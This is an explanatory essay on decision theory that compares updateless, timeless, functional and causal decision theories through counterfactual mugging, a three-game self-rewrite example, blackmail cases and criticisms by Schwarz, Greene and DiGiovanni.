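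Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program that takes the result of the coin flip as input and starts the agent off with $100. (Dai's predictor asks for money on heads, but heads and tails are swapped here to match the earlier examples.) On tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On heads, it runs the predictor's routine for predicting what S would return on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The agent gives each run a weight of one half, even though it has just received the input "tails", so with a perfect predictor, paying is better by $4,950 in expectation. The agent can't ignore the heads run, because the output of the predictor's routine depends on what S returns on "tails". Dai doesn't assume that the predictor is perfect, so his agent has to inspect the routine and judge how closely the prediction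 matches what S returns.

### Learning without updating

Dai's second example shows how an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The agent gives every possible order of the balls equal weight and never changes those weights.

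Suppose the first ball is red. What the agent says next, on the input "one red ball so far", affects its score only in the orders that begin with red. In four ninths of those, the second ball is red too. If the agent says p, its average score in these orders is

(4/9) × log p + (5/9) × log(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 4/9. An ordinary Bayesian, who throws out every order that begins with white, would also say 4/9. In Dai's sample run, the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, and then three whites. The agent's best predictions start at 0.5 and go to 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, then to zero once no red balls are left.

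So the updateless agent responds to evidence as well as any other agent when its response in one situation doesn't affect its payoff in the others. Counterfactual mugging doesn't meet that condition, because what the agent does on tails determines what it gets on heads.

Yudkowsky credited Dai in the comments with having found a reflectively consistent decision algorithm. Dai replied that he hadn't yet, because the proposal had "huge gaps". He had little idea how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics, or whether maximising expected utility makes sense in that case.

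### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky first congratulated Dai on treating a decision as the output of a computation, the central idea of TDT. He then said that counterfactual mugging remained a difficulty, because the agent updates on the coin before it chooses. He wrote that the problem was "not in the class of problems to which my TDT corresponds". Dai replied that his AI keeps its original probabilities whatever it sees, which Yudkowsky had missed when he read the post.

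On reflection, Yudkowsky thought there might be an argument that forces us to accept Dai's theory, much like the one that had led him to TDT. For an agent that expects counterfactual muggings, paying is the reflectively consistent behaviour. Dai had given a simple algorithm that produces this behaviour, so unless somebody found a simpler one, "we may have to accept it". Yudkowsky told Dai that he might have solved one of the open problems on the list, presumably the one Yudkowsky left unnamed a few days later in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Dai credited Nesov with both the problem and the no-update solution, and claimed only to have stated it more clearly.

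Yudkowsky's argument applies only to agents that *expect* such problems, and it depends on no simpler algorithm turning up. It also requires more than reflective consistency, as another idea in Dai's comments illustrates. Dai imagined an AI that answers every input as its creator would have wanted at the time of coding, judged by the creator's own decision theory. He conjectured that if the creator followed CDT, the AI would be reflectively consistent and would take one box in Newcomb's problem, but would defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The AI would not want to rewrite itself, but Yudkowsky would still think it had the wrong theory.

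Yudkowsky thought that a CDT agent that rewrites itself still lacks common sense. Its successor takes both boxes if the Predictor examined the agent before the rewrite, whereas a sensible agent would realise that "you should have been using TDT from the beginning" and that CDT had been a mistake. He admitted that such considerations are hard to formalise. A supporter of UDT can use the same words against TDT, since an agent that would have paid for a device an hour ago, but now refuses because it has seen the coin, has also failed to see that its theory was a mistake from the beginning. But this appeal to common sense restates premise 5, so it can't independently support it.

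### A googolplex of copies

Yudkowsky also named a drawback. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin while you sleep. If it lands tails, you wake up in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake up in green rooms. (A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros.) You wake up in a red room. How likely is it that the coin landed tails?

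If you wake in a red room, it seems almost certain that the coin landed tails, because a copy of you was bound to see red on tails, while nearly every copy sees green on heads. This is *anthropic* reasoning, which starts from the fact that you are one particular observer among those who might exist. But Dai's algorithm behaves as if the probability of tails were 50%. Suppose anybody who wakes in a red room can buy a ticket for c dollars that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Exactly one copy gets this offer whichever way the coin falls, so the number of copies in green rooms doesn't affect the calculation. Buying gains 1 − c dollars on tails and loses c on heads, an average gain of 0.5 − c, so the agent buys only if the ticket costs less than 50 cents.

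Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". He saw two ways to interpret it. In the first, the agent accepts the *self-indication assumption*, which treats its own existence as evidence for worlds with more observers. When it wakes, before it looks at the walls, the enormous number of copies under heads makes heads almost certain. Seeing red then counts against heads by the same factor, which brings the probability back to 50%. In the second, the agent gives up anthropic reasoning altogether. It knew in advance that some copy would see a red room either way, so it has learned nothing about the coin. Yudkowsky found it unclear whether the algorithm's behaviour made sense as a set of beliefs.

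One commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* answered that it isn't meant to. The theory has no belief updating, only decision theory, and it uses the probabilities that the agent's creator held when making the agent. So there is no probability, now that you are awake, that the coin landed heads, and no probability that you are a Boltzmann brain, a brain formed by chance out of random matter, complete with false memories. The only question is how much of what you care about can be affected by your algorithm. The commenter suggested that ordinary updating may be an approximation that works when the agent's actions meet certain independence conditions, as they do in the urn example.

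A second bet supports this reply. Suppose every copy can buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and must decide before seeing the colour of the room. If the agent cares about the total winnings of all its copies, it will pay almost a dollar, because a googolplex of tickets pay out on heads. If it cares about their average winnings, it will pay up to 50 cents. The agent has the same evidence in both cases, so its betting odds depend on its values as well as its beliefs, and one can't infer a probability from the odds alone.

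The reply removes the contradiction, but a person in the red room can sensibly wonder how the coin landed, and on this account the only answer is what to do about it. Not every updateless theorist goes that far. Benja accepted the updated probability as a belief about the coin. On that version, the anthropic puzzle remains a puzzle about belief, which UDT doesn't have to solve. Dai recalled that when he had a similar idea in 2001, he considered it "a really alien way of reasoning" that probably nobody could put into practice even if it worked.

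### Policy selection

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) separated UDT into two ideas. The first is *policy selection*, which means picking the best whole policy and then following it.

They illustrate it with a blackmail case. A researcher who can predict a wealthy AI perfectly has built a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if they predict that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million and pays, so the researcher releases it. An agent that compares policies sees that the researcher won't release the virus if its policy is to refuse, so it refuses.

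Soares and Fallenstein argue that policy selection outperforms updating wherever the two disagree. An agent that selects policies can always choose a policy that responds to each observation as an updating agent would, but an updating agent can't always act as if it had selected a policy. This is correct if we measure performance by the prior. An opponent will measure it after the observation, when someone who refuses to pay the predictor on tails is $100 better off than someone who pays.

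The blackmail case is a good argument against CDT but not against TDT. A TDT agent will also refuse to pay, because the release of the virus is downstream of its decision node, as the rescue is in Parfit's hitchhiker.

The second idea, which comes from TDT, is to intervene on the output of the agent's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein show that policy selection isn't enough without it. In their "retro blackmail" case, the researcher predicts the AI's behaviour from a stolen copy of its original source code, and the AI has a chance to rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides. A CDT agent with policy selection added still pays, because it treats the stolen copy's behaviour as independent of its own. It won't rewrite itself to fix this fault either, because it sees no causal benefit in doing so. They conclude that designers can't just give an AI the right goals and leave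 it to work out a good decision theory for itself.

### Actions or policies in functional decision theory

One might expect the 2017 paper, which Yudkowsky wrote with one of these two authors, to be built on policy selection. Yudkowsky and Soares do say in a footnote that in the formalisation they prefer, agents compare policies. But the formula they print compares actions, and they explain that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents, none of which they discuss. For an agent with beliefs P, a diagram G of what depends on what, and an observation x, FDT picks the action a that maximises

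E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )

Here V is the agent's resulting utility, E is the expected value, and "do" means intervening. The corresponding formula for CDT also conditions on x. FDT uses x only to select which node to intervene on, the one for "what my decision function returns when it observes x". So FDT intervenes on the agent's own computation, as TDT does, but without first conditioning on x.

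In their treatment of the transparent boxes, the Predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent, Fiona, sees that box B is full. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw box B *empty*.

- Leave the thousand: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Take the thousand: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

She leaves it. Although she can see the million, both sums give some weight to an empty box.

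The same reasoning can lose an unlucky agent a lot of money. In another of their examples, a blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 and will otherwise let a program publish a secret that does $1,000,000 of damage. She runs the program and sends the letter only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. An agent that always pays loses $1,000 every time. An agent that refuses receives the letter only when the blackmailer has made a mistake, so it loses $900 on average. Fiona therefore refuses even after she receives the letter, when she knows that paying $1,000 would save her $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

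In the transparent-box calculation, Fiona varies only her response to a full box and uses a guess, q, for her response to an empty one. Dai's 2009 algorithm likewise picks an output only for the input it has received. This can go wrong if, for example, a predictor puts two copies of an agent in rooms numbered 1 and 2 and pays them only if one says "A" and the other says "B". Each copy has to guess what it would have said in the other room, and their guesses may be inconsistent. An agent that compares whole policies immediately finds "A in room 1, B in room 2". In February 2010, a follow-up post on LessWrong treated the older procedure as a bug in UDT and replaced it with a search over whole policies.

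Counterfactual mugging doesn't have this complication, because the agent chooses only when the predictor asks for the $100. The FDT formula keeps the probability of heads at one half, so the expected value of paying is $4,950, the same as in a search over policies. Removing the step in which a TDT agent conditions on the coin is therefore enough to make it pay.

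## The view that the agent rewrites itself but keeps what it already knows

A programmer could remove the whole conditioning step from a TDT agent, but a TDT agent editing its own code would remove only part of it. The agent uses TDT to choose its successor, so it conditions on everything it has seen so far before working out which successor would do best. It has a good reason to stop *future* observations from changing the weights it gives to possibilities, because those changes would make it refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. But by its own calculation, it gains nothing by restoring weight to possibilities it has already ruled out.

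### What the agent would install

Suppose the agent rewrites itself at noon, and let K stand for what it knows at that moment. Choosing a successor is an ordinary TDT decision in which the possible outputs are pieces of code. If the payoff depends only on what the successor does and not on how the code works, the agent can simply compare policies. It installs an algorithm that follows the policy π that maximises

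Σ over worlds w of P(w | K) × U(outcome of π in w)

This is Benja's formula for updateless choice, with P(w | K) in place of P(w). The successor is therefore an updateless agent whose prior is whatever the TDT agent believed at noon. It uses what it sees after noon only to look up the action its policy assigns.

If the agent has ruled out a possibility by noon, every world in which that possibility holds has zero weight, and the successor will never raise that weight. But agents are often uncertain. Suppose the agent hasn't seen the coin, but a witness who is right 95% of the time has told it that the coin landed tails, and the predictor takes this report into account. At noon, heads still has a probability of 5%, so a successor that pays is worth 0.05 × $10,000 − 0.95 × $100 = $405, and the agent installs one. With these stakes, the agent would have to be more than about 99% sure of tails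 to prefer a successor that refuses to pay.

K also leaves out anything that depends on the agent's own output. If the agent saw a million dollars in a transparent box this morning, and the Predictor put it there because it expected the agent to leave the thousand this afternoon, the agent still installs a successor that leaves the thousand. The agent holds fixed only the facts that don't depend on its choice, such as how a coin landed.

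The successor has no reason to rewrite itself again. If someone offers at 3 o'clock to turn it back into a TDT agent, it judges the offer by its noon weights, under which no policy beats the one it already has. But a different starting theory would have led to a different successor. Yudkowsky made this point in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* about Drescher's proposal that an agent should keep revising which facts it takes into account until further revision changes nothing. An agent calculates the benefit of each revision using its current theory, so agents that start with different theories may reach different end points, and some might cycle without reaching one.

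### Three muggings and a rewrite at noon

An invented example shows what TDT and CDT agents would become. An agent plays three counterfactual muggings in one day, each with its own fair coin. The stakes are the usual $100 and $10,000, the predictor is never wrong, and each dollar is worth the same to the agent. The agent knows all the rules by 10:00 but can rewrite its code only at noon.

- **Game A:** The predictor tosses the coin at 11:00 and shows the agent that it landed tails. It will ask for the $100 at 1:00.
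- **Game B:** The predictor tosses the coin at 11:00 and makes its prediction immediately, by simulating the agent's whole day, including the rewrite at noon. It hides the result until 2:00, when it will ask for the $100 if the coin landed tails.
- **Game C:** The predictor tosses the coin and examines the agent at 3:00. If the coin lands tails, it will ask for the $100 at 4:00.

The table shows what each algorithm does when the predictor asks for the money.

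| Algorithm | Game A | Game B | Game C | Expected winnings at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDT with the 10:00 prior | Pays | Pays | Pays | $14,850 |
| TDT's successor | Refuses | Pays | Pays | $9,900 |
| CDT's successor | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | $4,950 |
| TDT without a rewrite | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | $0 |

Each game is worth $4,950 to an agent that would pay on tails. The last column averages over all the ways the three coins might land, including those where coin A lands heads.

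The UDT agent uses the weights it had at 10:00, when each coin was equally likely to land heads or tails. Seeing tails at 11:00 doesn't change those weights, so it pays in all three games. The TDT agent that doesn't rewrite itself has already seen tails each time the predictor asks for money, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses.

In game A, the TDT agent already knows at noon that the coin landed tails, so a successor that pays is worth −$100 and one that refuses is worth $0. Installing a successor that pays would change what the predictor expects, but that matters only if the coin landed heads. The CDT agent also knows that the coin landed tails, so its successor refuses too.

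In game C, the toss and the examination both come after the rewrite. A CDT agent can see that rewriting itself at noon will cause the predictor to expect payment at 3:00, and a TDT agent reaches the same conclusion through its decision node. Both value a successor that pays at $4,950.

At noon, the TDT agent would not want to become the UDT agent in the top row. It would value that agent at −$100 + $4,950 + $4,950 = $9,800, compared with $9,900 for the successor it actually installs, so it would pay up to $100 to avoid becoming a UDT agent with the 10:00 prior. At 10:00, it would have paid up to $4,950 to become one immediately instead of waiting until noon.

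At 10:00 the predictor hadn't made any predictions yet, so a CDT agent that could rewrite itself then would install a successor that pays in all three games. Delaying the rewrite until noon costs the CDT agent $9,900, compared with $4,950 for the TDT agent. The difference comes from game B.

### Why the two theories disagree about game B

In game B, neither agent knows at noon how the coin landed, and the predictor has already made its prediction. The CDT agent intervenes on its physical act of rewriting, which can't affect anything that happened at 11:00. Let q be the probability the CDT agent assigns to the predictor having expected it to pay.

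- Install a successor that pays: 0.5 × q × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000q − $50
- Install a successor that refuses: 0.5 × q × $10,000 = $5,000q

A successor that refuses is worth $50 more whatever q is, so the CDT agent installs one. The agent gets nothing, because the predictor has foreseen this.

The TDT agent intervenes on the output of its computation at noon. The simulation ran that computation too, so the prediction is downstream of the decision node.

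- Install a successor that pays: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Install a successor that refuses: $0

Soares and Fallenstein draw the same contrast for their retro blackmail case, where the researcher works from the AI's original source code. They prefer an agent that reasons that the version of itself in the researcher's prediction will also consider a rewrite and reach the same conclusion. In game B, the simulated agent reaches a simulated noon and installs whatever the real agent installs.

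In game B, a CDT agent doesn't install a successor that pays, even though such a successor would earn the most. The agent estimates each successor's earnings while holding the prediction fixed. By that estimate, agents who install a successor that pays do well because they were lucky in what the predictor expected of them, and the rewrite only loses them money.

The TDT agent's choice depends on what the predictor took into account, not on when it made the prediction. If the predictor had looked only at the agent's code at 11:00 and assumed that the code would stay the same, the prediction would not depend on the choice at noon. A TDT agent that knew this would install a successor that refuses in game B. The table also covers only the case where the CDT agent is sure it is not the simulation. If it thought it might be the simulation, it could reason that its choice at noon would cause the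 prediction, and it might then install a successor that pays.

Soares and Fallenstein give another example of how the date matters to a CDT agent. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, the agent and its copy can each rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4.

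At time 1, the CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change and both would get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that opportunity, it turns down the same rewrite at time 3, because it now regards the copy's choice as independent of its own. Its preferences haven't changed, and it has learned nothing surprising. A TDT agent in the same position cooperates without any rewrite, because it and the copy run the same computation. So a CDT agent can change its mind about the best successor just because time has passed, whereas a TDT agent changes its mind when it observes something.

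The cut-off in CDT's successor is therefore a time. For a rewrite at 7 a.m., Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* summarises the successor as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am", where LDT ("logical decision theory") is a name for theories like TDT and UDT. The cut-off in TDT's successor depends instead on what the agent knew when it rewrote itself. The successor is updateless about what it learns after the rewrite, but it has already updated on what it learned before.

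Evidential decision theory (EDT) also has a successor. The online essay *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* considers a predictor that makes its prediction before an agent goes updateless and approaches the agent afterward. CDT's successor refuses to pay, because going updateless can't have caused the prediction. EDT's successor can still pay, because going updateless is evidence of what the predictor expected. An EDT agent in the three games would therefore end up with the same $9,900 as a TDT agent.

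### An AI whose maker was already in the game

A 2009 exchange on LessWrong raised the same issue for Dai's imagined AI, which answers as its creator would have wanted. Another commenter asked what this AI would do if its creator were already playing a counterfactual mugging.

The predictor begins the game before R starts writing S, and R doesn't know about it. S later learns that the coin landed tails and that the predictor is waiting for $100. The commenter thought that S would pay if the game had begun after R wrote S, and asked whether S would refuse in this case. S might also know that R would have written the same code if the coin had landed heads. Should S serve the R in the tails world or the R in the heads world?

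One answer was that there is no puzzle. R thinks such a game is very unlikely to be under way, but if one is, heads and tails are equally likely, so R's expected utility at the time of coding is higher if S pays.

The commenter replied that this depends on how R makes decisions. If R follows CDT, R reasons that any prediction about S has already been made. Whatever that prediction was, S does worse by paying than by refusing, so R writes an S that refuses. The reply was that S would indeed do whatever R's decision theory prefers, because R gives S its own decision theory, prior, utility function and memory.

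Like the agent at noon in game B, R doesn't know the result of a game that has already begun. If R follows TDT, it writes an S that pays, provided the prediction depends on what code R writes. This is why it matters that R would have written the same code if the coin had landed heads. But if R had already seen the coin land tails, as in game A, it would write an S that refuses. The code that a TDT maker writes depends on what the maker knows when writing it, even if the game began long before. S knows that the coin landed tails, but it learned this too late to affect the weights R gave it.

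The commenter had a stronger requirement in mind. If another agent, Q, created R, then perhaps R should write S to use Q's beliefs, even where R has since learned more. The commenter saw these creations as stages of one computational process and thought it shouldn't matter which stages we label as creators, but didn't know how to turn this intuition into something one could prove or disprove.

If the intuition is right, it removes the cut-off at noon. The agent at 10:00 would count as the creator of the agent at noon, and its successor would pay in game A as well. But it is hard to know where to stop, since Q may have a maker too. Human makers got many of their dispositions from evolution, which has no beliefs to go back to.

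### A device, a patch or a general rewrite

The agent could win $10,000 from the predictor by buying a device that forces it to pay, or by adding a single exception to its code, without replacing its whole algorithm.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes binding yourself in this way as turning your future self into an automaton. Your future self just carries out your plan instead of deciding based on its own information and goals. But a binding device doesn't change how the agent evaluates paying, so an agent that has seen tails will remove the device if it can easily do so.

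A narrow patch has the same weakness if the agent can still edit its code. Suppose the agent adds the rule "pay in game B" and otherwise stays a TDT agent. At 2:00 it learns that the coin landed tails. The rule requires it to pay, but it still uses TDT to evaluate edits and calculates that deleting the rule would save $100. It deletes the rule, as the predictor foresaw. To work, the patch would also have to cover the decision whether to delete it.

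A general rewrite avoids this problem because the successor also uses its noon weights to evaluate edits. By those weights, becoming an agent that deletes the rule on seeing tails costs $4,950. In the three-game example, the agent can edit its code only at noon, so patches for games B and C would earn as much as a general rewrite. An agent that can edit itself at any time needs the general version. It would also need some assurance that the new code will do what the agent intends. Demski's *Understanding Trust* approaches this problem with mathematical results about agents that preserve their properties when they modify themselves.

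Another drawback of a patch is that it covers only problems the agent has thought of. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes the general alternative as a "meta-commitment". The agent commits to doing whatever it would have wanted to commit to at the time if it had known about the problem. An agent that makes this commitment at noon will pay in game C even if it first hears of the game at 4:00, because it would have wanted to commit to paying if it had known the rules at noon but not how the coin would land.

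Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in his 2010 paper with an agent called Reena. He distinguishes a precommitment, which requires the agent to give something up, from a resolution, where the agent settles on an act in advance and then does it. Reena is "resolute", so she doesn't need a precommitment device. She adopts a fully general resolution instead of making a new one for each problem, and this turns her into Gloria, his imaginary agent who always makes the decision with the best lottery over outcomes.

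The time of the resolution matters, however. Gloria would pay in all three games, and so will Reena if she adopts her resolution at 10:00. But if she adopts it at noon and uses TDT to decide what it should cover, she will leave out game A, because she already knows that paying in that game brings her nothing. She will act like Gloria only in problems whose outcomes she hadn't yet learned when she made the resolution.

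Yudkowsky cautions that a third algorithm might do better than both the old one and the patched one, and here one does. For the TDT agent at noon, leaving its code alone is worth $0, adding a patch for game C is worth $4,950, and installing an algorithm that pays in both B and C is worth $9,900. An agent that compared only the first two options would add the patch and gain half of what it could have.

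The claim that the agent would rewrite itself into an updateless agent with a noon prior also holds only if nothing but its policy matters in the problems it expects. Suppose it also expects to play Dai's version of the prisoner's dilemma at 5:00, where a CDT player does better than a TDT player. Its best successor would then behave like a CDT agent in that game and be updateless elsewhere.

### How much the cut-off matters

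Soares and Fallenstein consider CDT's cut-off a serious defect. Problems from before the rewrite can keep arising after it, since anyone with a copy of the agent's original code can create a new one, as the researcher does in retro blackmail.

The CDT agent might even pay to avoid a patch against blackmail. If it is certain that the simulated version will not adopt the patch, it expects the researcher to release the virus whatever it does. It would then lose $100 million by paying the researcher, but if patched it would refuse and lose at least $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent would pay $49 million to prevent the patch. Rewriting itself earlier doesn't help, because a CDT agent treats the simulated version as independent from the moment it comes into existence.

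TDT's successor doesn't have this weakness. Like TDT itself, it refuses to pay in retro blackmail, because the researcher's prediction is downstream of its decision node. But it gives up the money it could have won in possibilities it had already ruled out. In game A, the $10,000 would go to an agent that saw the coin land heads, and by noon the TDT agent knows it isn't that agent.

A defender of this cut-off can use the distinction that *Two Types of Updatelessness* draws between "all-upside" and "mixed-upside" updatelessness. In the all-upside type, the agent that makes the choice also gets the benefit. In the mixed-upside type, the benefit goes to other possible versions of itself that the agent no longer believes in, and whether there is any benefit depends on the prior. The essay puts counterfactual mugging in the mixed-upside type, and says that some decision theories can capture the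 all-upside gains without the mixed-upside ones.

At noon, the TDT agent sees game B as all-upside because it gives heads a probability of one half and so expects to gain from installing a successor that pays. In game A, only a version of itself that it no longer believes exists could gain. Someone who cares only about all-upside gains can therefore reject CDT's successor and accept TDT's. But if the coin has landed tails, game B becomes mixed-upside at 2:00, and the successor still pays. Anyone who defends the cut-off on these grounds has to explain why the agent's view at noon should determine what its successor does at 2:00, when its view at 10:00 didn't determine what to do at noon.

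Critics regard the cut-off as a sign that TDT was the wrong theory to begin with. One participant in the 2009 discussions on LessWrong didn't want to become a TDT agent for this reason. A TDT agent could rewrite itself into something closer to UDT, but a CDT agent could also rewrite itself into something closer to TDT, and nobody there took that as a defence of CDT. A later critic objected that the rewritten TDT agent's values are still wrong, because they give no weight to counterfactual possibilities that don't lie in the future of the rewrite.

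Others are less worried, arguing that if we trust an agent's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself. This is a reasonable reply to the worry that we can't predict exactly what the successor will be like, but it doesn't answer the critic, who doubts the original agent's decisions, including the one about game A.

UDT also has a cut-off. An updateless agent with the 10:00 prior would refuse to pay in a mugging if it had seen the coin land tails at 9:00. Dai's agent gets its weights from its designers, and those weights may reflect what the designers knew when they chose them. So a supporter of UDT who objects to the noon cut-off has to say which earlier time would be better, and why.

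For a designer, the difference between TDT and updateless decision theory may be small. A TDT agent that rewrites itself as soon as it is switched on, before it has observed anything, ends up with the same prior as an updateless agent that started with the same beliefs. The only disadvantage of starting with TDT comes from what the agent learns before it rewrites itself. A CDT agent, however, will still give in to retro blackmail even if it rewrites itself just as quickly.

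## The view that refusing after the coin has landed is correct

Some philosophers think a TDT agent is right to keep its $100 after seeing the coin land tails, even if an hour earlier it would have paid thousands of dollars for a device to stop itself from doing so. They accept that being a payer is worth $4,950 before the toss, but deny that this determines what the agent should do afterward. They therefore reject the fifth premise of the argument for being updateless from the start.

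Most of the arguments for this view come from defenders of CDT, who developed them for Newcomb's problem or for blackmail. A TDT agent disagrees with CDT about both, so a defender of TDT has to check whether each argument also supports taking two boxes.

### Rachel loses the toss

Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, wishes she were like the one-boxer Irene, but still thinks she was right to take the $1,000, because the million was never available to her. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes another of Joyce's versions of Newcomb's problem, which illustrates Rachel's position. On Monday, a psychologist who predicts people well stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Refusing the bill now won't put any money in the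 account.

Suppose Rachel and Irene each play a counterfactual mugging, and both coins land tails. Irene pays $100 and Rachel refuses. Rachel can admit that before the toss she would have liked to be someone who pays, since she would then have had an even chance of winning $10,000. But her coin landed tails, so paying $100 now won't win her anything.

Rachel's case is stronger here than in Newcomb's problem, where Irene ends up with $999,000 more than Rachel, who has to explain why this doesn't count against her. If the coin lands tails here, Irene ends up $100 poorer, so Yudkowsky's reply that Rachel needs to envy only Irene's choice doesn't apply.

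A TDT agent can give Rachel's answer in the mugging and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. It agrees with her that an agent should choose the best available option. But it thinks the million was available to her, because the prediction depended on her choice, whereas how the coin lands in the mugging doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

Irene's best reply is that people like her make more money as a group. If a thousand Irenes and a thousand Rachels each play once, about 500 Irenes win $10,000 and 500 lose $100, so the Irenes make about $4,950,000 in total and the Rachels make nothing. Rachel can answer that she is choosing for one person, whose coin has already landed. Both have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether to compare everyone who plays or only those who see tails.

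### Two ways to count who does better

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that this choice of comparison undermines the claim that functional decision theory (FDT) outperforms CDT. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper.

In one of Schwarz's examples, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well, though not perfectly, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, because the blackmailer has already made the demand and you can no longer avoid it. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from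 neutral premises.

His more important point is about how to measure success. Those who pay do far better if we compare only people who have received the demand, but those who would refuse may do better if we compare everyone the blackmailer might have approached. Schwarz accepts that the second comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole life. But the engineer's choice would depend on the agent's surroundings. If somebody punished FDT agents by giving them worse options, the engineer should build something else.

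The engineer could also change what the agent wants and leave its decision theory alone. Schwarz imagines a prisoner and her clone who each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish prisoner who follows CDT confesses. If she instead cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, silence is better for her if the clone stays silent and no worse if the clone confesses. Similarly, a proud person might prefer ruin to giving in to blackmail.

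An engineer could apply this method to the mugging by giving a TDT agent a dislike of refusing that outweighs the loss of $100. The agent would update on seeing tails and still pay, so paying doesn't require an updateless theory. But a simple dislike of refusing would also make the agent pay a predictor who guesses at random. The engineer would have to add exceptions for such cases, whereas an updateless agent works out for itself when paying is worthwhile.

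Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents have worse lives than CDT agents. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. The example seems to count against TDT as well, because a TDT agent wouldn't treat its own existence as fixed either. One can reply that the comparison with CDT is uneven, because the CDT agent's father also follows FDT. If the father had followed CDT, he would have chosen not to have children, and the CDT agent wouldn't exist.

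In his review, Schwarz also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares describe their theory. They often write as if an agent should consider what would happen if it performed an act. But in the blackmail case, most of the benefit of refusing comes from situations in which no demand arrives and the agent has nothing to refuse. Schwarz recommends that they describe the agent as supposing that FDT *outputs* the act. Likewise, in the mugging, the whole benefit of paying comes from heads, where the agent pays nothing. An updateless theorist can accept this correction, since Dai's algorithm already compares outputs of a program, as does TDT.

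The correction raises another problem, which TDT shares. A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing something mathematically false. Schwarz points out that there are no good models for reasoning from such a supposition. In ordinary mathematics, a false supposition implies every statement, including contradictory claims about what box B contains.

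### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene also thinks the answer depends on what we compare, but he defends the comparison that favours one-boxers. He treats a decision theorist as a kind of scientist, like a pharmacist testing whether a drug works. An experiment varies one thing, holds other things fixed, and measures the result. In decision theory the result is how well the agent does, and we can vary either the agent's act or its whole decision theory.

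An experiment that varies the act in Newcomb's problem holds the prediction fixed, so everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have by taking one. An experiment that varies the decision theory has to start when the agent adopts the theory. The Predictor examines the agent after that, so agents whose theory recommends one box tend to get the million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks that someone who cares only about causal effects can still favour one-boxing. He applies the same reasoning to the transparent boxes.

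Greene requires a suitable experiment to have agents with accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, and rewards that do not essentially depend on which theory the agents use. The last condition excludes Schwarz's punishment of FDT agents but not Newcomb's problem, where the Predictor rewards a predicted choice of one box, whatever theory produced it. He therefore rejects the complaint that the Predictor rewards irrationality. He thinks that people who judge rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational agents end up poorer in such problems.

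He tests theories because he thinks an agent's rationality shouldn't hold it back. Lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can prevent an agent from getting what it wants. When agents don't differ in these ways, he expects the most rational ones to do best.

In counterfactual mugging, removing differences in luck means averaging over heads and tails, which gives payers $4,950 and refusers nothing. Rachel will object that she already knows the coin landed tails and must choose given that. If we hold tails fixed and vary only her act, refusing leaves her $100 better off. Greene makes clear what the two sides are measuring, but the test of theories he prefers assumes that rationality should make an agent successful on average, and Rachel doesn't share that assumption.

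Greene says that if the prediction came before the agent was born, an experiment would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality. So the causal version of his approach supports paying only if adopting a decision theory could still have influenced the predictor. An agent that first adopts a theory after its coin has landed tails gains nothing by adopting one that pays.

### A different decision-maker after the toss

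In an online essay, DiGiovanni gives a more general reason for ignoring what one would have wanted earlier. He draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, on which you at 10:00 and you at 11:00 are different decision-makers. The two have mostly the same values but different evidence, and neither has authority over the other. The later you has to consider the earlier you only as it would any other agent it might need to coordinate with.

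In the mugging, given the evidence each has, the earlier agent is right to want its later self to pay and the later self is right to refuse. Even if the agent ends up with less on average than a payer would, neither self has chosen badly.

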